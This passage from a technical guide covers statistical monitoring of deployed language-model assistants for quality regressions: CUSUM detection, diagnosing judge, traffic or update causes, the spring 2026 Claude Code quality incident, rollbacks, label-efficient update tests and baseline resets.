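CUSUM needs a stable period before the change, and long conversations may not have one. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested three models in 100-turn dialogues about tasks such as tracking a budget or the stock in several warehouses, with an exactly answerable question at every turn. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions never became harder. With a correct summary of the current state instead of the conversation history, accuracy stayed between 65% and 71% after turn 20.

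Most of the signals a team could observe without knowing the right answers gave no warning. For GPT-4o-mini, accuracy fell from 61% to 8% over the dialogue, while the similarity between repeated replies to the same prompt rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A model that has lost track of the stock can still reason consistently from the wrong number, and a measure of logical coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47.

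Accuracy also collapsed in the dialogues with a constant level of difficulty, which were meant to show normal behaviour. In most settings, no threshold on accuracy kept false alarms below 5%. With the other measures, the detectors caught at most 11% of the planned changes in difficulty within 33 turns.

Şenol also replayed results from an earlier experiment with short mathematics tasks, treating each whole session as one observation. At one point in the replay, the sessions switched from omitting the model's earlier replies to including them. Including these replies had lowered GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 90% to 69%. With false alarms limited to 5%, the best configuration had a detection rate of 6.7%, barely above the false-alarm rate.

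#### Detectors that did not transfer

Replacing the history with the correct summary removed the collapse and left only the planned changes in difficulty. Şenol developed detection rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. A CUSUM on accuracy detected the change within 33 turns in 6 of 18 dialogues with Llama-3 70B and in 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A coherence rule raised an alarm in 11 of the 18 Llama dialogues and 16 of the 18 Gemma dialogues, but it also raised false alarms in 6 of 12 Llama dialogues and 3 of 12 Gemma dialogues without a change.

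The original CUSUM averaged over 20 turns and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. Şenol later tried a CUSUM on the individual values, with turns 1 to 30 as a fixed baseline. It detected 13 of 18 changes for GPT-4o-mini, 14 for Llama-3 and 15 for Gemma. But with the threshold set on GPT-4o-mini, it also raised false alarms in 3 of Llama-3's 12 unchanged dialogues. Şenol designed this version after seeing the original results, so it provides weaker evidence than a test planned in advance. It also needs the right answers, which a deployed monitor doesn't have, and it can't detect the early collapse, which happens within the baseline period.

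#### Why one conversation is too short

A single conversation contains too little data to reveal a moderate decline. Suppose accuracy starts at 80% and the monitor checks the average of 20 turns once, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Accuracy must then drop by at least 24 percentage points for the monitor to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the monitor instead checks after each of 67 turns and divides the 5% among these checks, the drop must be at least 38 points. In simulations of the actual detectors, the drop had to be about 50 points, but the planned changes lowered accuracy by only 10 to 30.

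Pooling conversations helps because the noise in their average shrinks with the square root of their number. When Şenol averaged six simulated dialogues turn by turn, a drop of 20 points was large enough to detect, and with 18 dialogues 10 points was enough. These simulations assume a stable baseline, so pooling alone doesn't help detect a decline that starts at the first turn. Şenol's models were also fairly weak, and even the harder questions were too easy to test a newer model, Gemma 4 31B. A stronger assistant may decline later or more slowly.

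A risk-adjusted CUSUM that accounts for the turn number could detect an update that makes long conversations decline faster, but it would treat the usual decline as normal.

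## What to do after an alarm

An alarm means the scores have probably changed. The cause may be a change in the assistant, its users or the judge, or the alarm may be false. It makes sense to date the change and rescore stored replies first, because these checks take the least work and can spare the team from reading hundreds of conversations. If the alarm concerns severe harm, the team should roll back the latest update before looking for the cause.

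### Dating the change

CUSUM's last reset gives one estimate of the date the change began, but the team also needs to know how far off that date could be. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025) shows how to compute a set of plausible dates after an alarm from any detector. The method rules out a date as too early if the observations after it still look like the baseline, and as too late if the observations just before it already look changed.

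In their simulations, a CUSUM took about 13 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation, and the 90% sets contained 9 to 12 dates on average. The sets grew to between 15 and 25 dates when neither distribution was known exactly. In the running example, a CUSUM with a threshold of 5.3 raises its alarm on the Friday of week 3. The method gives a 90% set of six days when applied to the daily totals, from the Saturday of week 2 to the Thursday of week 3, and this set includes the true date, Monday.

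The 90% guarantee applies only when the alarm follows a real change. Saha and Ramdas prove that for a detector with a finite ARL, no set of dates up to the alarm can have a guarantee that also covers false alarms.

### Judge, traffic or assistant

The next step is to check whether the judge has changed. Li's guard window allows time for anchor scores to arrive one by one, but after an alarm the judge can rescore the whole anchor set at once. A shift in the average gap between its scores and the human labels suggests that the judge has changed. The judge should also rescore several thousand stored replies from before the change. If its false-positive rate has risen from 1% to 2%, it will flag about 50 more of 5,000 good replies than it did originally.

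A change in logging can also look like a change in the assistant. Boris Cherny, who works on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, explained on Hacker News (as bcherny) that one setting hid the model's thinking from the interface without affecting the thinking. A monitor that measured the visible thinking would have registered a sudden drop. *MOSS* (2026) describes a monitor for search and recommendation systems with a separate alert for sudden improvements, because these are more likely to come from a data problem than from real progress.

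The table shows what the main checks should find for five possible causes. For the last column, the current system answers prompts from before the change, and today's judge scores both the new replies and the stored ones.

| Cause | Anchor scores | Refusal rate by topic | New version against old, recent prompts | Current system against stored replies, old prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More medical questions | Same | Same | Same | Same |
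| Harder medical questions | Same | Medical rises | Same | Same |
| Faulty update | Same | Affected topics rise | Worse | Worse |
| Bad documents that both versions use | Same | Affected topics rise | Same | Worse |
| Stricter judge | Changed | Most topics rise | Same | Same |

If the overall refusal rate has risen but the rate for each topic has not, the traffic has shifted and a rollback won't help. Breaking the rate down by software version, settings or session length is also useful, because it can isolate a fault that affects few users.

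The team then compares the plausible dates with its log of releases. The log should include changes to system prompts, default settings, tools, documents and the judge, as well as new models. A match is weak evidence if the team releases often. For example, if it releases every two days, a six-day window contains three releases on average. If there is no release in the window, the team should suspect a shift in the traffic, an unannounced change by a provider or a false alarm. A gradual rollout makes the date harder to match, but it lets the team compare users of the old and new versions on the same days.

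#### Replaying prompts and reading replies

To test a suspected update, the team runs stored prompts through the versions before and after it. *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring the share of requests whose outcome changes, for example from an answer to a refusal or a referral to a person. These changes show people which replies to inspect, though a change isn't necessarily a fault. In the earlier example of paired replies, this reduces the reading from 1,000 prompts to 14. The method misses answers that get worse without becoming refusals, so the team also needs to score answer quality.

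The old version also has to be rerun. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if the old release now fails as well, the comparison no longer has a fixed reference. The fault may then lie in the infrastructure or the test. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found 28 defects in the tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for AI agents, and 12 of them appeared after its release. Repairing the benchmark changed agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points.

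People should read a mixed sample of replies from before and after the estimated change, without knowing which period each reply comes from. If they find unjustified refusals equally often in both groups, the judge may have changed or the alarm may be false. If the new refusals follow a new policy, the team has to update its labels. If the refusals concern a kind of request that was absent before, a shift in traffic is the likely cause.

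#### Deciding on a rollback

A rollback makes sense when the replay shows that the new version is worse, readers confirm it, and the harm outweighs what the update improved. In the running example, each day of delay causes about 1,000 extra refusals. But rollbacks don't always work. In experiments with embodied agents, which act through a body such as a robot's, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports that about 80% of rollbacks succeeded and that task performance recovered only partially. The team should therefore keep monitoring after a rollback. Confirming that the refusal rate has returned to 2% takes about two days, roughly as long as detecting the rise. If the rate stays at 3%, either the update was not the cause or the rollback did not take effect.

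### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes:

| Change | In effect | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Users who kept the default |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
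| System prompt line that limited the length of replies | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic made the first change on purpose because long thinking could make the interface appear frozen. In its tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less intelligent. The bug came from an attempt to save time when users resumed old sessions. The software should have deleted old reasoning once, but it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive.

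The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation, and neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the faults. An unrelated change to how the interface displayed thinking hid the bug in most command-line sessions, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm its cause. The length limit had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later used a broader set of evaluations to measure the effect of removing each line from the system prompt. One of these evaluations showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

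#### What a monitor might have detected

Anthropic's account doesn't say which change detectors were in use, so we can only infer what the designs described earlier might have detected. Checks that send the letter "x" or border inputs to the API would have missed all three changes, because the API was unaffected.

Comparing paired replies at high and medium effort would probably have revealed the first change. But Anthropic already knew that quality would fall slightly, and underestimated how much users would mind. A better detector would not have corrected that judgement, though monitoring user feedback might have shown the problem sooner.

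A fixed list of tasks, each in a fresh session, could not have triggered the bug. Replayed prompts would also have missed it unless the replay included the idle hour. A separate monitor for resumed sessions had the best chance of catching it. Suppose these sessions make up 5% of traffic and the bug raises their failure rate from 10% to 20%. The overall rate rises only from 10% to 10.5%, and evidence accumulates about 16 times as fast in a CUSUM on resumed sessions as in one on all sessions. The bug also made requests miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Counting cache misses might have revealed the bug without any judge.

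The length limit was in effect for only four days, and its effect was small, a 3% drop. A Hacker News discussion from early 2026, copied on frontpage, describes an outside tracker that gave Claude Code a fixed set of programming tasks every day. It apparently used 50 tasks, and a daily result had to move by 14 percentage points to count as significant. If the 3% drop means three percentage points from an accuracy of 50%, a tracker would need about 2,200 runs for an 80% chance of detecting it, or 44 days at 50 runs a day. Running the same tasks with and without the length limit is more efficient. If the limit changes the result on 10% of tasks, about 860 tasks are enough, and the team can run them before release.

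The release log alone would not have been enough to identify the length limit as the cause, because Opus 4.7 came out on the same day. Monitoring each model separately would have helped, since the release of a new model can't explain a decline in Opus 4.6.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* mentions a user's claim that the length instructions remained in the system prompt after the announced reversal. Whether or not this is true, a team should check the running system after a rollback instead of relying on the log.

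### Finding the fault that matters most

When several faults overlap, the largest change in the data may not be the one that does the most damage. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, estimate how much performance a team would recover by repairing each fault. Their method needs labelled data from before the faults and works as follows:

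1. Reproduce the current faults in the old data, for example by deleting customers' ages as often as they are now missing.
2. Reweight the old data to match today's mix of customers, using only information that the faults have not affected.
3. Run the model and score its predictions against the known labels.
4. Repeat the test with one fault repaired. The difference is the estimated gain from that repair.

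Accounting for today's mix of customers made the estimated gains more accurate for every combination of dataset, type of fault and performance measure. In one example, a model predicted which customers would cancel a music subscription while five simulated faults developed over 12 weeks. In week 6, many users' profiles were missing, but restoring them would have helped little, while correcting the payment categories would have helped most. In week 12, updating the outdated activity data would have lowered the F1 score.

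The experiments used tabular data and simulated faults, and mostly assumed that engineers had already identified each fault. The method also missed a sharp decline in week 8 that had another cause. A language model team can apply the same idea by replaying labelled conversations with all current changes in place, then undoing one change at a time. Anthropic tested single lines in the system prompt in a similar way.

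### Judging an update with few human labels

After a replay, people still have to decide whether the new version is better or worse. They can skip prompts where both versions give the same answer, because these can't contribute to a difference in accuracy. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses this to approve an update without labels if the versions disagree rarely enough. In experiments, mostly with classifiers, 56% of harmless updates passed this way. When labels were necessary, the method needed a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling prompts at random. Its guarantee doesn't cover open-ended replies scored by a judge.

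SOLD, a method from *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026), reduces the number of labels further. Each prompt's outcome is 1 when the update fixes a wrong answer, −1 when it makes a right answer wrong, and 0 otherwise, so the average outcome is the change in accuracy. SOLD tests whether accuracy has improved, worsened or stayed within a tolerance. A judge predicts every outcome, people label one prompt at a time, and their labels correct the judge's average prediction. Betting tests limit the chance of a wrong decision no matter when labelling stops.

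The main question is which prompts to label. A common rule, Neyman allocation, favours prompts where the judge's prediction is uncertain, because this minimises the variance of the estimate. The rule works badly when the judge is confident. If the judge assigns 99% probability to only the new version being right, the rule rarely selects that prompt, so its label gets a large weight when it is selected. A large bet would then lose everything if the old version turned out to be the right one, so all bets have to stay small, even if this never happens. SOLD avoids this by giving each prompt a labelling probability at least proportional to how far its outcome could fall below the prediction.

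In the hardest simulated case, the number of labels Neyman allocation needed rose from 1,426 with a 93.3% accurate judge to 2,743 with a 99.9% accurate one. SOLD needed 518 with the more accurate judge. Zhou and colleagues also tested model updates on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. On average, Neyman allocation needed 9.5 times as many labels as SOLD, and random sampling corrected by the same judge needed 1.4 times as many. No method made a wrong decision in 9,600 runs.

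The tolerances in these tests were between 2 and 10 percentage points. A team that wants to detect a one-point rise in refusals needs a smaller tolerance and probably more labels. SOLD evaluates a fixed pool of prompts, so its decision applies to users only if the pool resembles their traffic.

### Restarting the monitor

Before monitoring resumes, the team resets the CUSUM to zero and decides whether to keep the old baseline. It should keep the baseline after a false alarm or a successful rollback, because the assistant is still supposed to refuse 2% of requests. If the judge has changed, the new judge can rescore replies from the original baseline period, which adjusts the baseline without accepting any decline in the assistant. After a shift in traffic, a risk-adjusted monitor can keep its expected refusal rate for each kind of question, and only the monitor of the raw refusal rate needs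 a new baseline. The team should estimate a baseline from new replies only when it has deliberately accepted a change in the assistant.

Setting a new baseline too soon after an alarm can make a decline permanent. Suppose the team responds to the alarm in week 3 by estimating a new baseline from that Monday to Friday, when the assistant refused 138 of 5,000 conversations. The baseline becomes 2.8%. If the true refusal rate is 3%, a new CUSUM designed to detect a rise of one percentage point drifts downwards. The monitor therefore raises no alarm while the assistant continues to refuse about 1,000 extra requests a day.

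The same mistake can happen after a false alarm. CUSUM raises a false alarm when chance produces a run of refusals that looks like the change it was designed to detect. In the running example, the observed refusal rate over the last two days or so before a false alarm will therefore be about 3%, even though the true rate is still 2%. A baseline estimated from those days would be too high, and the monitor could miss a later rise to 3%.

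Automatic baselines can cause this problem without anyone deciding to restart. To catch slow declines, *MOSS* compares the average of the last seven days with that of the last 30. Once a fault has lasted 30 days, both averages contain only faulty data and the difference disappears.

When a new baseline is justified, the team should run the old and new versions side by side for a while. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a bridge test, in which a new version can replace the old reference only if a lower confidence limit shows that performance has fallen by no more than a tolerance set in advance. Losses can still add up over several replacements, but the total cannot exceed the sum of the tolerances if the confidence limits hold. For example, with a tolerance of 0.2 percentage points each time, five replacements can then raise the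 refusal rate by at most one point.
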